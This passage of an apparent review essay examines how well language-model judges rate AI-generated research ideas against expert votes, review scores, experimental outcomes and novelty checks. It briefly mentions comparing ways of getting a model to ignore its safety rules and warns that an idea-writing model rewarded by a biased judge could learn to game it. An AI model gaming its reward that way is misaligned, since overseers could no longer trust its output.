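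The paper also does not explain how several votes on an item became the one verdict used to test the models. The leaderboard's total suggests that the repeated comparisons drew 3,888 votes on 1,675 items, or 2.3 votes each. The method matters because combining votes reduces noise. In the simple example with *p* at 0.684, a model that always chose the favourite would match a single vote 68% of the time and the majority of three votes 76% of the time. If the team had discarded pairs on which two experts disagreed, the same model would score 82%.

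Chen and colleagues also call the agreement they found comparable to the 56.1% in the Stanford study. The similarity means little, because the Stanford figure measures how well two halves of the reviewers agreed on the best and worst ideas, not how often two people agreed on the same pair. The Stanford study compared its model judges with the average of all the reviews, an easier target than the human reviewers had, but even the best model scored lower than the humans.

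Ties can make model judges seem to agree with humans more than humans agree with each other, even when it is clear how agreement was calculated. In the study by Ma and colleagues, model judges gave exactly the same verdict as a human in 64% to 65% of cases, while the two humans matched in 44%. One human called a tie in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, while the other human and both models did so in at most 17%. If only opposite preferences count as disagreement, the models' advantage shrinks to less than three percentage points.

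A fair test would use the pairs that several experts judged. For each pair, researchers would set aside one expert's vote at random, then measure how often a second expert matched it and how often a model did, with the same rule for ties. Chen and colleagues have released their data, so if it includes the individual votes, other researchers could run this test without recruiting more experts.

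## Checking model verdicts against peer review and experimental results

The experts in Idea Arena and Ideation Arena read the same untested proposals as the model judges. Conference reviewers have more evidence because they read finished papers with results. Experiments are an even stricter standard because they show which of two methods worked better.

### Accepted papers and fresh ideas

Si and colleagues built a ranker on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that picked the accepted ICLR paper in 71.4% of pairs, but it did much worse on new ideas. They took the top and bottom quarters of their study's proposals by average review score and checked whether the ranker put each one in the correct half. It did so 53.3% of the time, slightly below the 56.1% agreement among reviewers.

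Other model judges did no better on the new ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 51.7% when it scored proposals one at a time. GPT-4o reached 50.0% by scoring and 45.0% by comparing, and the reviewer from AI-Scientist reached 43.3%. All five results are multiples of 1/60, which suggests that the test had 60 proposals. The standard error is then about 6.5 points, so none of these judges differed reliably from chance.

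Part of the fall from 71.4% to 53.3% comes from a change in how accuracy is measured. If a judge's scores follow a bell curve and it picks the better paper in 71.4% of pairs, it will put only about 66% of papers in the correct half. The comparable fall is therefore about 12 points, or roughly two standard errors.

Finished papers may also be easier to tell apart, even when rewritten as plans. A paper describes the version of a method that survived testing, so even with the results removed, the plan reflects choices the authors made because of them. Conference submissions probably vary more in quality than the Stanford proposals, which all followed one template and concerned prompting. Reviewers also agree more often about papers, which makes their judgments a less noisy standard.

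A model may also have seen the papers or their reviews in training. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) tested several judges on 74 ideas from accepted and rejected ICLR 2024 papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data extended well past the conference, matched the acceptance decisions best. According to the paper, this may reflect contamination rather than an ability to judge ideas.

### LigBench and corrected review scores

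A larger test from August 2026 uses review scores instead of acceptance decisions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, collected 11,164 papers from ICLR 2024, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024. A language model reduced each paper to its aim, main advance, methods and experimental design. The researchers converted the review scores to a scale from 0 to 5 and corrected for differences between conferences:

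corrected score = original score − conference average + overall average

The average overall rating was 2.740 at ICLR 2024, 2.918 at NeurIPS 2024 and 2.825 across all papers. The correction therefore lowers a NeurIPS paper's score from 3.10 to 3.01 and raises an ICLR 2024 paper's score from 3.05 to 3.14, which reverses their order. It assumes that the conferences' papers were equally good on average. That is doubtful because NeurIPS normally publishes the reviews of a rejected paper only if its authors agree, so the NeurIPS papers in the collection may be better.

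The judges then compared 269 pairs of papers on similar subjects. The table shows how often they picked the paper with the higher corrected score:

| Judge | Overall rating | Contribution | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 61.5% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 82.0% | 69.5% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6% | 71.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 51.4% | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 71.4% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
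| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 50.6% | 59.8% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 75.5% | 70.1% | 75.1% |

The two Qwen models were trained on 15,000 other pairs, with explanations that a larger model had written to fit the known answers. The smaller model's accuracy rose from chance to about 71% on every criterion. None of the test papers were in the training data, so the improvement shows that a judge can learn something general about what reviewers prefer.

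Most of GPT-5's mistakes were on pairs with similar scores. In the pairs it misjudged, the corrected scores differed by an average of 0.114 points for overall rating, 0.196 for contribution and 0.138 for soundness. The gap for overall rating is smaller than the 0.178-point difference between the ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2024 averages. For pairs that close, which paper scores higher can depend on how the scores were corrected or on which reviewers a paper got.

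GPT-5's accuracy is almost too good. Huang and Zhou estimate that the average review score of an ICLR 2025 paper has a reliability of 0.663, which means that its correlation with the paper's underlying quality is at most √0.663, or about 0.81. If both follow bell curves, a judge who knew the true quality of every paper would order a random pair as the review scores do with probability

1/2 + arcsin(0.81)/π ≈ 0.80.

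GPT-5 reached 82% when given short summaries without results. The test pairs may have been easier than random ones, and the estimate comes from only one of the three conferences. GPT-5 also came out after all these papers were public, so it may have memorized some of them.

A judge that ranks papers correctly won't necessarily rank model-written ideas correctly either. LigBench rates a new idea by repeatedly comparing it with similar papers and updating the idea's score by an Elo rule. Accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers received an average overall rating of 2.55 and rejected ones 2.04. Ideas that GPT-5 wrote without an agent received 3.69, and those from the Chain-of-Ideas agent using GPT-5 received 3.47. GPT-5's untested ideas were therefore rated further above accepted papers than accepted papers were above rejected ones, more likely because the judge favours the way models write proposals than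 because the ideas are better.

Wang and colleagues also had AI researchers judge 100 pairs of ideas. The researchers agreed with GPT-5 on 71% of pairs for overall rating, 79% for contribution and 73% for soundness. Agreement was highest on contribution, although that was GPT-5's weakest criterion when its verdicts were compared with review scores.

### Does comparing beat scoring?

The usual argument for tournaments is that language models are better at comparing than at scoring. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) supports this with a system in which language models compared conference papers in pairs. With enough comparisons, the system's rankings identified high-impact papers much better than ratings did. Huang and Zhou point out that most of those ratings were 6 or 7, so they did little to distinguish the papers.

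The evidence is mixed, however. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) argues for training models specifically to compare papers, but it also cites a report that pairwise rankings estimated review scores poorly and that attempts to improve them mostly failed. On the Stanford proposals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about one more answer in 60 right when it compared proposals instead of scoring them, while GPT-4o got three fewer right.

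Pairwise comparison can look better than scoring just because a model's scores are too high. Suppose reviewers give five papers 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and a conference rejects everything below 6. A model gives the same papers 7.0, 7.1, 7.2, 7.6 and 8.0. It ranks them in the same order as the reviewers, but a cutoff of 6 accepts all five. Rejecting the model's three lowest-scored papers instead would match all of the conference's decisions.

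In October 2026, Huang and Zhou checked for this problem on ICLR 2025 submissions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

1. The model scored every paper from 1 to 10 three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. It also compared papers in pairs, and the researchers stretched the resulting Elo ratings to run from 1 to 10.
2. They rejected every paper with a score below 6. Direct scoring caught only 0.5% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo caught 61.4%.
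3. They then moved the line separately for each method until it rejected 59.5% of the papers, the same share as the reviewers. For direct scoring, the line moved from 6 to 7.67.
4. They compared the new decisions with the reviewers' scores. Moving the line doesn't change the order of the papers, so any remaining difference between the methods comes from how well they order them.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At the original line, direct scoring had a kappa of 0.004 and Elo had 0.076. After the adjustment, direct scoring's kappa rose to 0.112, while Elo's hardly changed, at 0.079. Elo's apparent advantage had come from spreading the scores over the scale, not from ordering the papers better.

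Neither method was good enough to make decisions alone. A single human reviewer, compared with the average of the others, reached 0.341, and rejecting every paper would have been right more often than either method. The adjustment requires knowing the true rejection rate, so it is useful for testing the methods but is not a ready-made procedure.

Someone looking for a few good ideas needs to separate the best from the rest, but doesn't need a rejection line. Direct scoring makes this hard because many papers can tie for the top score, as 87 of 232 did in a smaller sample. But 60.9% of those 87 were above the reviewers' acceptance line, compared with 55% of the top 20 by Elo, so choosing at random among the tied papers would have worked about as well as using Elo.

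These results come mainly from one inexpensive model, and the Elo ratings depended on the order of the matches. The results also depend on the standard used to check the verdicts. For 126 papers with citation counts, Elo ratings correlated with citations at 0.308, direct scores at 0.238, and reviewers' scores at 0.568. Pairwise comparison may suit some models and tasks, but researchers can't assume it works better than direct scoring without testing it.

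Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem as scores. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the results from 1,099 ICLR submissions whose reviewers had broadly agreed that the methods were sound or unsound. Twelve models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals on average. When instructed to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but their approval of sound ones also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%. The average of their accuracy rates on the two groups hardly changed, from 59% to 58%.

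People did better than models with the same limited information. Twelve researchers judged a subset of 327 proposals between them, without seeing any results. The study's percentages imply that they matched the conference reviewers' label on 260, or 80%. The best model result on this subset was 68%, and calling every proposal unsound would have scored 64%. People can therefore spot some flaws before anyone runs an experiment, at least in Ho and colleagues' data, which leave out borderline cases.

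### Predicting which idea works better

Review scores still depend on opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) instead asked which of two ideas performed better on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores. For example, if the ideas are two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety rules, the better one is whichever succeeds more often.

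The researchers took the pairs from conference papers in language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. A language model extracted the ideas and results from each paper and summarised the ideas without the results. If an idea came from earlier work, the model summarised the original paper, because authors often describe competing methods briefly or unfavourably. Both ideas in a pair had to come from the same set of experiments, since results from different papers may reflect different test conditions. The winner was the idea that did better on more benchmarks. The researchers discarded ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

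Students then checked the test pairs against the papers. A common labelling mistake was treating a high score as good on a measure where lower is better. Over four rounds of checking, the rate of wrong labels in the samples fell from 11% to 2.5%. This left 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the cutoff for the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1. The training set contained another 6,000 older pairs.

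The system's search agent looks for studies published before June 2024 that bear on either idea or its components. It summarises the full text of each paper, because abstracts often leave out results that help with a prediction. A version of GPT-4.1 that was fine-tuned (trained further for this task) on the older pairs then reads the summaries and picks a winner.

On the full test set, this system was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. Other untuned models, including OpenAI's o3, were about as inaccurate even with the same search results. Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before the answer did not help, probably because the training examples came from its own unreliable reasoning.

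Wen and colleagues describe the untuned models as no better than random guessing, but their scoring rule was stricter than this description suggests. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as wrong. Under this rule, a judge that flipped a coin each time would score 25%. A judge that always followed some irrelevant feature, such as the first letter of the title, would score about 50%. A judge that was consistent on 70% of pairs and right on 74% of those could also score 52%. The untuned models may therefore have had some skill that their inconsistency hid.

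### The comparison with experts

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 language-processing researchers to compare with the system. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs in their own area, taking about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of pairs, while the system was right on 64.4%. Counting only the most accurate researcher for each topic raised the human figure to 60.0%, but that figure is generous because the team chose those researchers using the same 45 pairs.

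The system got 29 pairs right and the majority vote 22. The difference has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the study is fairly weak evidence that the system beats experts and stronger evidence that experts find the task very hard. On average, a researcher's answer matched the majority of the five on 75.1% of pairs. That indicates little agreement beyond chance, because the majority includes the researcher's own vote, and five people flipping coins would match their own majority 68.75% of the time.

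The team also tested the system on 33 pairs, each comparing an unpublished idea from the Stanford execution study with an existing method. The system was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Coin flips would do at least this well about 8% of the time. The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the unpublished ideas won, because a judge could do well by always picking whichever type won more often.

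### Smaller models trained on leaderboards

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (May 2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which list the scores of many methods on the same benchmark. Each label compares two ideas on one benchmark, so an idea can win on one benchmark and lose on another.

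They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. One learned to name the winner directly, and the other learned to give reasons first through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training rewards the correct ones. The test again counted a verdict as correct only if the model picked the right winner in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

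| Judge | Language-processing pairs | Newer pairs from other fields | Pairs from Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.1% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to name the winner | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, untrained for this task | 61.1% | 46.0% | not reported |

The untrained model scored below chance because its verdicts usually depended on the position of the ideas, so very few were consistent. Training removed most of this position bias. It also made a small model much better than GPT-5 at judging language-processing pairs, but the small model had almost no advantage in other fields.

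The main test was also less of a forecast than the one by Wen and colleagues. No idea appeared in both the training and test sets, but the two sets drew on the same leaderboards and years, so a model could learn which kinds of method do well on a benchmark and apply this to other entries on the same leaderboard. The model's reasons are also not always informative. The version in the table sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea more recent, although the descriptions gave no dates.

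### What current models can predict without special training

The near-chance results for untuned models date from 2025, and newer models do better on at least one related task. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose and make 288 changes to working programs for eight machine-learning competitions, then run the programs. Five models then predicted the new scores without seeing them.

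Claude Opus 5.5 was the best predictor, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the 269 ideas with usable results. Its R² was 0.49, meaning that its predictions and the actual changes shared about half their variation. Kimi K3 was the weakest, with 69% of directions correct and an R² of 0.13. All five models underestimated large changes.

In a simple model where outcomes follow a bell curve, the idea with the highest prediction beats the average idea by √R² times as much as the best idea does. That fraction is √0.49, or 70%, for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. A judge that is wrong about many individual ideas can therefore still prevent many wasted experiments.

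The task was in some ways easier than judging a research proposal. The models saw the existing program, its score and the exact code change, and the three strongest models predicted less well when given only the idea. Half the ideas came from prompts asking for changes that would lower the score, which probably made it easier to guess whether the score would rise or fall. But Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas, which is encouraging for tournaments where a model judges its own ideas against others.

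Records of earlier experiments further improve models' predictions. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), a study of more than 2,600 experiments, reports that such records raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. With a fixed number of experiments to choose, the records increased the best improvement found by 15.8%, and even records from other research settings increased it by 11.6%. Models are also gradually getting better at such predictions. In *TasteVal* (2026), models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and from the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. Based on the models' release dates, the error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. For comparison, always predicting the best score so far gives an error of 0.561.

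### Leakage from training data and from hindsight

All tests on published research risk leakage, in which information about the answer reaches the judge. A cut-off date prevents the simplest kind, in which the model has read the paper. Wen and colleagues applied a cut-off date to both the model and its searches. Ho and colleagues repeated their test with ICLR 2026 papers and models whose training had ended earlier. These models approved 77.5% of the unsound proposals, compared with 73.9% in the full set, so memory of the papers does not explain why models approve so many unsound proposals.

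A cut-off date does not remove hindsight from the descriptions. Authors write about a method after learning that it works, and a model that summarises the paper may describe the winning method more confidently or in more detail, even when told to leave out the results. LigBench is especially vulnerable to this because it prompts the model for the problems the paper solved or its advances over earlier work.

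Wen and colleagues looked for such shortcuts. They had a language model suggest features that might distinguish winning from losing descriptions, and kept 289 that applied to a reasonable share of the pairs. Their system was right on 81.3% of pairs when the feature pointed to the winner and on 68.5% when it did not. It tended to favour complex and specialised ideas, but no single feature explained its success. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea did not lead the system to choose it. New experiments are the safest test, since nobody knows the results when the judge makes its prediction.

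### What a benchmark win leaves out

A benchmark win is an objective but narrow measure. In the pairs from Wen and colleagues, a method that wins by a tenth of a point on three benchmarks out of five counts the same as one that wins easily on all five. The label doesn't account for computing power, so a method that needs ten times as much can still win. It also reflects any unfairness in the published experiments, such as authors tuning their own method more carefully than the methods they compared it with.

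Such a test excludes many good ideas. Wen and colleagues removed papers that aimed to understand or rethink a problem rather than improve a score. A proposal that exposes a flaw in a popular benchmark might matter more than any method that wins on it, but it has no score to predict. An original method may also lose at first to an older one that researchers have spent years refining, so a judge trained on these results would learn to prefer the refined method.

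### An outcome-trained judge in an idea tournament

An outcome-trained judge would be most useful for rating expected effectiveness, because experiments can settle that criterion. Reviewers in the Stanford execution study also overrated the agent's ideas most on effectiveness. A tournament could use the trained judge for effectiveness and leave significance to researchers. Keeping the two verdicts separate would stop an idea from winning overall because it is likely to produce a trivial improvement.

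Researchers could also use outcomes to decide which judges to trust. This is a better test than am-ELO's, which measures how well a judge agrees with the overall ranking. If researchers carried out even a few dozen of the competing ideas, they could weight each judge, including the trained one, by how often it had predicted the results.

Wen and colleagues suggest using their system as a reward when training models to write ideas. Its weaknesses would then matter much more. A small bias toward complex methods does little harm in a single comparison, but a model rewarded thousands of times by the judge's verdicts could learn to make every proposal more complex. Mule and colleagues propose a similar use and acknowledge that they have not yet measured how well their judge would work when an agent uses it to choose among new ideas.

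## Why models judge novelty poorly

An experiment can show that a method works, but not that it is new. *Chain of Ideas* reports that GPT-4o and the experts in Idea Arena agreed less on novelty than on any other criterion. One reason is that "novel" has at least three meanings, and a method for checking novelty may not measure the one that matters to the researcher.

### Three meanings of novelty

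In the strictest sense, an idea is novel if it is absent from the literature. A single earlier paper containing the idea disproves its novelty, but no search can fully prove it, because the search may have missed such a paper.

An idea can also be novel in the sense that it surprises a reader. This kind of novelty depends on the reader as much as on the idea, since a statistician may recognise a method that a language-processing researcher has never seen.

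Finally, an idea can differ from the other ideas the same model produces. The Stanford agent's drafts were fairly alike, even after its duplicate filter. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) compared the titles of about 100 of the agent's proposals with the titles of 100 human papers on each of 12 topics. Measured by title embeddings, the proposals were on average only 76% as spread out as the papers. An idea can differ from everything else in its batch and still copy a published method.

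A judge who checks a proposal against the literature needs a rule for what counts as the same idea. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) uses a five-point scale, on which an idea that combines known approaches in a new way or applies them in a new setting gets a 3, "somewhat novel". *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) uses only two categories and counts both kinds of idea as novel. Two judges using different rules could therefore agree on every fact about a proposal and still disagree about whether it is novel.

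| Method | What it compares the idea with | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model directly | Whatever the model retains from training | Whether the idea looks unfamiliar to the model |
| Retrieving papers and comparing | The papers that the search returned | Absence from those papers |
| Embedding distance from papers | The overall content of each paper | Distance in subject and wording |
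| Embedding distance from other drafts | The agent's own ideas | Variety within the batch |
| Review by experts | What they remember and, if allowed, look up | Surprise, and partly absence from the literature |

### Asking a model directly

The simplest way to check novelty is to give a model the idea and a definition of novelty and ask for a verdict, as Idea Arena did with GPT-4o. Without search, the model can't account for papers published after its training ended, and it often misses earlier ones. Gupta and Pruthi tested models without search on disguised copies of published papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the copying in 1.3% of cases and GPT-4o in 32.7%, but GPT-4o had an advantage because it had written the copies.

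A model that can't recall the relevant paper can judge only how original the text sounds, which tends to favour text written by models. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) describes a "novelty mirage" in which model judges rated model-written research questions as highly novel and, in direct comparisons, strongly preferred them to questions based on the authors' own papers. When the judges were instead prompted to assess how narrowly a question stuck to its source material, their answers matched people's views of how obvious the question was.

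### Retrieving papers and asking for a match

A search gives the judge something to compare the idea with. The Stanford agent's check, as Gupta and Pruthi describe it, has three steps:

1. A model writes search queries for Semantic Scholar, using the results of each search to write the next query. It stops after ten rounds or 100 papers.
2. The model scores the papers for relevance and keeps the ten most similar.
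3. It compares the proposal with each of the ten and discards the proposal if any of them is substantially the same.

The CoI agent's novelty check searches just three times and rejects only near-copies. The model outputs 1 for a near-copy or 0 for anything else, along with the number of the most similar paper. An original idea and one that takes most of its method from a single paper can therefore both get a 0. The paper number may be more useful than the verdict, because a researcher can read that paper.

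If the search misses the relevant paper, the model can compare everything correctly and still give the wrong verdict. The check can also fail to flag ideas assembled from several papers. If a proposal takes its method for finding errors from one paper and its method for correcting them from another, neither paper matches the whole proposal, so a check that looks for a single match will pass it. Whether that is a mistake depends on the definition of novelty, since the combination itself may be new. Such proposals are common because language models strongly favour ideas that combine existing work, as earlier comparisons with human papers showed.

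### Measuring embedding distance

A program can also reject an idea if its embedding is too similar to the embedding of any earlier text. SciMON compares ideas with published papers, while the Stanford agent compares them only with its own drafts, using a similarity threshold of 0.8. The Stanford filter therefore measures variety among the agent's drafts and provides no evidence that an idea is absent from the literature.

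An embedding represents a text's subject and wording as well as its method. The right threshold also depends on the embedding model and the topic. A threshold of 0.8 would have rejected nearly every proposal that Chen and colleagues compared, because the proposals' average similarity was about 0.93.

### How a known method can pass both checks

Rewording can hide a known method from a keyword search and an embedding threshold. Self-consistency, for example, takes the most common of several answers. Suppose a proposal called "Narrative Convergence" describes the same procedure as a panel of independent narrators who each give an account of the problem, with the account most of them converge on becoming the answer.

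The agent takes its search terms from the proposal, such as "narrative convergence" and "panel of narrators", so the search returns papers about storytelling and group decisions. It misses the paper on self-consistency, which uses terms like "sampling", "reasoning paths" and "consistency". The model correctly finds that none of the retrieved papers matches, and the proposal passes the novelty check.

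For the embedding check, suppose an embedding has only three numbers, which represent how much a text is about reasoning in language models, about counting repeated answers and about discussion among people. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such simple meanings. If the original paper is (4, 3, 0) and the proposal is (4, 1, 4), their similarity is

(4×4 + 3×1 + 0×4) / (√(4² + 3² + 0²) × √(4² + 1² + 4²)) = 19 / (5 × 5.74) = 0.66.

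This is below 0.8, so the proposal passes again. The program can also wrongly reject a new idea. A second proposal might use the original paper's vocabulary to describe something nobody has tried, such as using disagreement among the answers to decide what to ask the user. If its embedding is (4, 3, 1), its similarity to the original paper is 0.98, and the program rejects it.

Gupta and Pruthi found that one of the example proposals the Stanford team had published describes an existing method in new terms. "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" proposes a way to measure how unsure a language model is of its answer. Its method corresponds step by step to one in a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, who confirmed the match. The proposal calls the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". It had passed the agent's own check, and the Stanford reviewers had not noticed the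 resemblance either.

### Experts who searched for the sources

Gupta and Pruthi recruited 13 experts to find out how common such cases are. Reviewers normally score an idea without suspecting copying, but Gupta and Pruthi told these experts to assume it and look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with the Stanford agent's code, four proposals that the Stanford team had published, and ten papers by AI-Scientist. For the new proposals, each expert named a specialist topic, received five proposals on it and chose three.

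The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method of one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant a significant part of the method mixed two or three earlier papers. For every document with a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the researchers behind the suspected source and adjusted the score if those researchers disagreed.

Source authors confirmed scores of 5 for seven documents and 4 for five, together 24% of the total. Another six documents scored 4 or 5, but their source authors could not be reached. Including them raises the share to 36%. The published counts show that source authors ruled on 18 claims and lowered six of them below 4. If they had upheld the six unconfirmed claims at the same rate, the total would be 16 documents, or 32%.

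With 50 documents, the 24% figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 37%. The rate was higher among the published examples (five of 14, or 36%) than among the new proposals (seven of 36, or 19%). Gupta and Pruthi think their results are probably a lower bound, because the experts had limited time to search. But experts told to assume copying may see it too readily, and source authors may be quick to recognise their own work.

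The experts did not search for the sources of human-written proposals in the same way, which is the study's biggest gap. Human researchers reuse methods too. Zhong and colleagues had a model judge compare agents' proposals and human-written papers from 2026 with earlier literature on automated research. The human papers restated an earlier approach or research plan many times more often than the agents' proposals did. This does not make the proposals more original, partly because research groups often continue their own projects and a paper can cite the work it builds on. But it does mean that we can't conclude from the 24% figure that agents copy more than people do, only that many proposals that look new are not.

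### How the automatic detectors did

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could find the sources. They had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers, then measured how often each detector caught the copying:

| Detector | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Model that searches Semantic Scholar, then compares | 51.3% | 68.5% |
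| Model relying on memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

In a smaller test, neither OpenScholar, a research tool that searches 45 million papers, nor Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, detected any of the 36 copies.

The models were good at recognising a copy when they had the source, so most failures came from the search. If they judged retrieved sources equally well, the search found the right paper for about 58% of copies with Claude and 77% with GPT-4o. The test was relatively easy because each copy had a single source and the sources came from an earlier Semantic Scholar search. It also included no original proposals, so a detector that labelled everything a copy would have scored 100%.

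The check did far worse on the agent's own proposals. It removes only about 1% of them, yet experts confirmed borrowing in 19% of the new proposals that had passed. If that share holds for all proposals that passed, the check caught at most about one borrowed proposal in 20. This estimate rests on only seven cases, but it suggests that the 51% from the artificial test is much too high.

A better search can help a lot. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems searched a collection of 100,000 papers for the sources of 200 model-written ones, each made by merging two to four real papers. The best system put 85.4% of the sources in its first ten results and 96.3% in its first 100. It used every sentence of a model-written paper as a separate query and combined keyword search with embeddings.

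Searching with the whole document did much worse. Keyword search put 57.7% of the sources in the first ten results, and embeddings 44.5%. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think keyword search did well because technical terms often survive paraphrasing. It failed on the self-consistency example only because the proposal had replaced those terms too.

These figures probably overstate how well the same methods would work on proposals. The organisers chose test papers that still contained recoverable traces of their sources, and a full paper has many more sentences to search with than a short proposal. The collection also contained every source.

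### Comparing an idea facet by facet

Shahid and colleagues tried to improve both the search and the comparison. Their checker collects papers by keyword and by searching for passages that resemble the whole idea, then keeps the 100 papers whose embeddings are most similar to the idea's. A language model re-ranks these by how well they match the idea's application, purpose, mechanism and evaluation, placing papers that match all four first. GPT-4o receives the top ten, along with 15 example ideas that experts had labelled, and decides whether the new idea is novel.

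Separating the facets should help with cases like "Narrative Convergence", because a paper can match the mechanism even if it describes the subject differently. But the first selection still depends on keywords, passages and embeddings, so the re-ranking can't recover a paper that this step missed.

The paper reports that its new checker agrees with experts about 13% more than existing checkers do. That figure is the relative increase in Cohen's kappa, from 0.52 with the Stanford agent's prompt to 0.59 with the new checker. Both used GPT-4o and received the same ten papers for each idea, so the comparison tests the prompt and the labelled examples, not the search. Of only 32 test ideas, the new checker judged 26 correctly (81%) and the Stanford prompt 25 (78%), so the whole gain comes from one idea.

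An ablation tested the search separately, on 58 ideas that were not novel:

| Version | Ideas correctly called "not novel" |
|---|---|
| Full system, with re-ranking by facet | 89.7% |
| Re-ranking by general relevance | 13.8% |
| Embedding filter without re-ranking | 10.3% |
| Passage search alone | 8.6% |
| Keyword search alone | 5.2% |

The fall from 89.7% to 13.8% is surprising because the two versions shared about eight of their ten papers on average. Either the decisive paper must usually have been one of the other two, or the verdicts must have been very sensitive to small changes. The sample contained no novel ideas, so the test can't show whether the full system also rejects novel ones. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that the same people labelled both the 15 examples and the test ideas, so the checker may have picked up their particular view of novelty.

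### What the 2026 benchmarks show

The largest test of novelty scores is RINoBench, by Schopf and Färber. It contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Each idea comes with the titles and abstracts of an average of about 25 related papers, so the judge doesn't have to search for them. The correct answer is a score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel), based on the reviewers' novelty ratings.

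The main measure is macro-F1. For each of the five scores, F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's uses of that score that are correct) with recall (the share of ideas with that score that the judge finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for each of the five scores, so the rare 1s count as much as the common 3s. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested newer models in August. The last two rows of this table follow from the distribution of scores in the 277 test ideas and are not from either paper.

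| Judge | Macro-F1 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2% | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.2% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 0.8 |
| Random guesses in the reviewers' proportions | about 20% | 1.20 |
| Always answering 3 | 9.6% | 0.86 |

By macro-F1, none of these models did better than random guessing. Their scores were closer to the correct ones on average than random guesses would be, but hardly closer than those of a judge that always answers 3, because the models mostly answered 3 or 4. In the first study, none of the seven models correctly labelled any idea "not novel". In the second, only Gemini 3 Pro correctly gave any idea a 1 or a 5. Its F1 scores for the five categories average 17.3%, although the paper's table gives 15.3%, so it may have been slightly better than the other models. Stronger models have been released since these studies.

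The models' explanations matched the reviewers' much more closely than their scores did. GPT-5 mentioned about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Schopf and colleagues conclude that models can often identify more about an idea's novelty than their scores reflect. Another explanation is that GPT-5 mentions more points, since it added about as many valid points as the reviewers had made. A judge that lists every argument on both sides will include the decisive one, even if it can't tell which one that is.

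To test their explanation, Schopf and colleagues had open models reason about an idea without scoring it. At the end of the reasoning, they recorded the model's internal state, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained a simple statistical classifier on RINoBench's other 1,104 ideas to predict the score from these numbers. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the best result, a macro-F1 of 25.2%, and the other eight models ranged from 20.0% to 24.4%. The classifier used the full range of scores more evenly but did only slightly better than random guessing. The internal states therefore seem to contain only a little information about novelty.

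*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had models assess the novelty of 1,684 papers from the EMNLP 2023 conference, using the novelty claims in each paper's introduction. Even the best model covered only about 27% of the points that reviewers had made. The figure on RINoBench was much higher, at 86% to 90%, but the two studies count matches differently. NovBench counts a point as covered only if its embedding is close enough to that of a sentence in the model's assessment, while RINoBench has a language model compare the arguments. The embedding measure may miss points that a model made in different words.

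### The limits of the human standard

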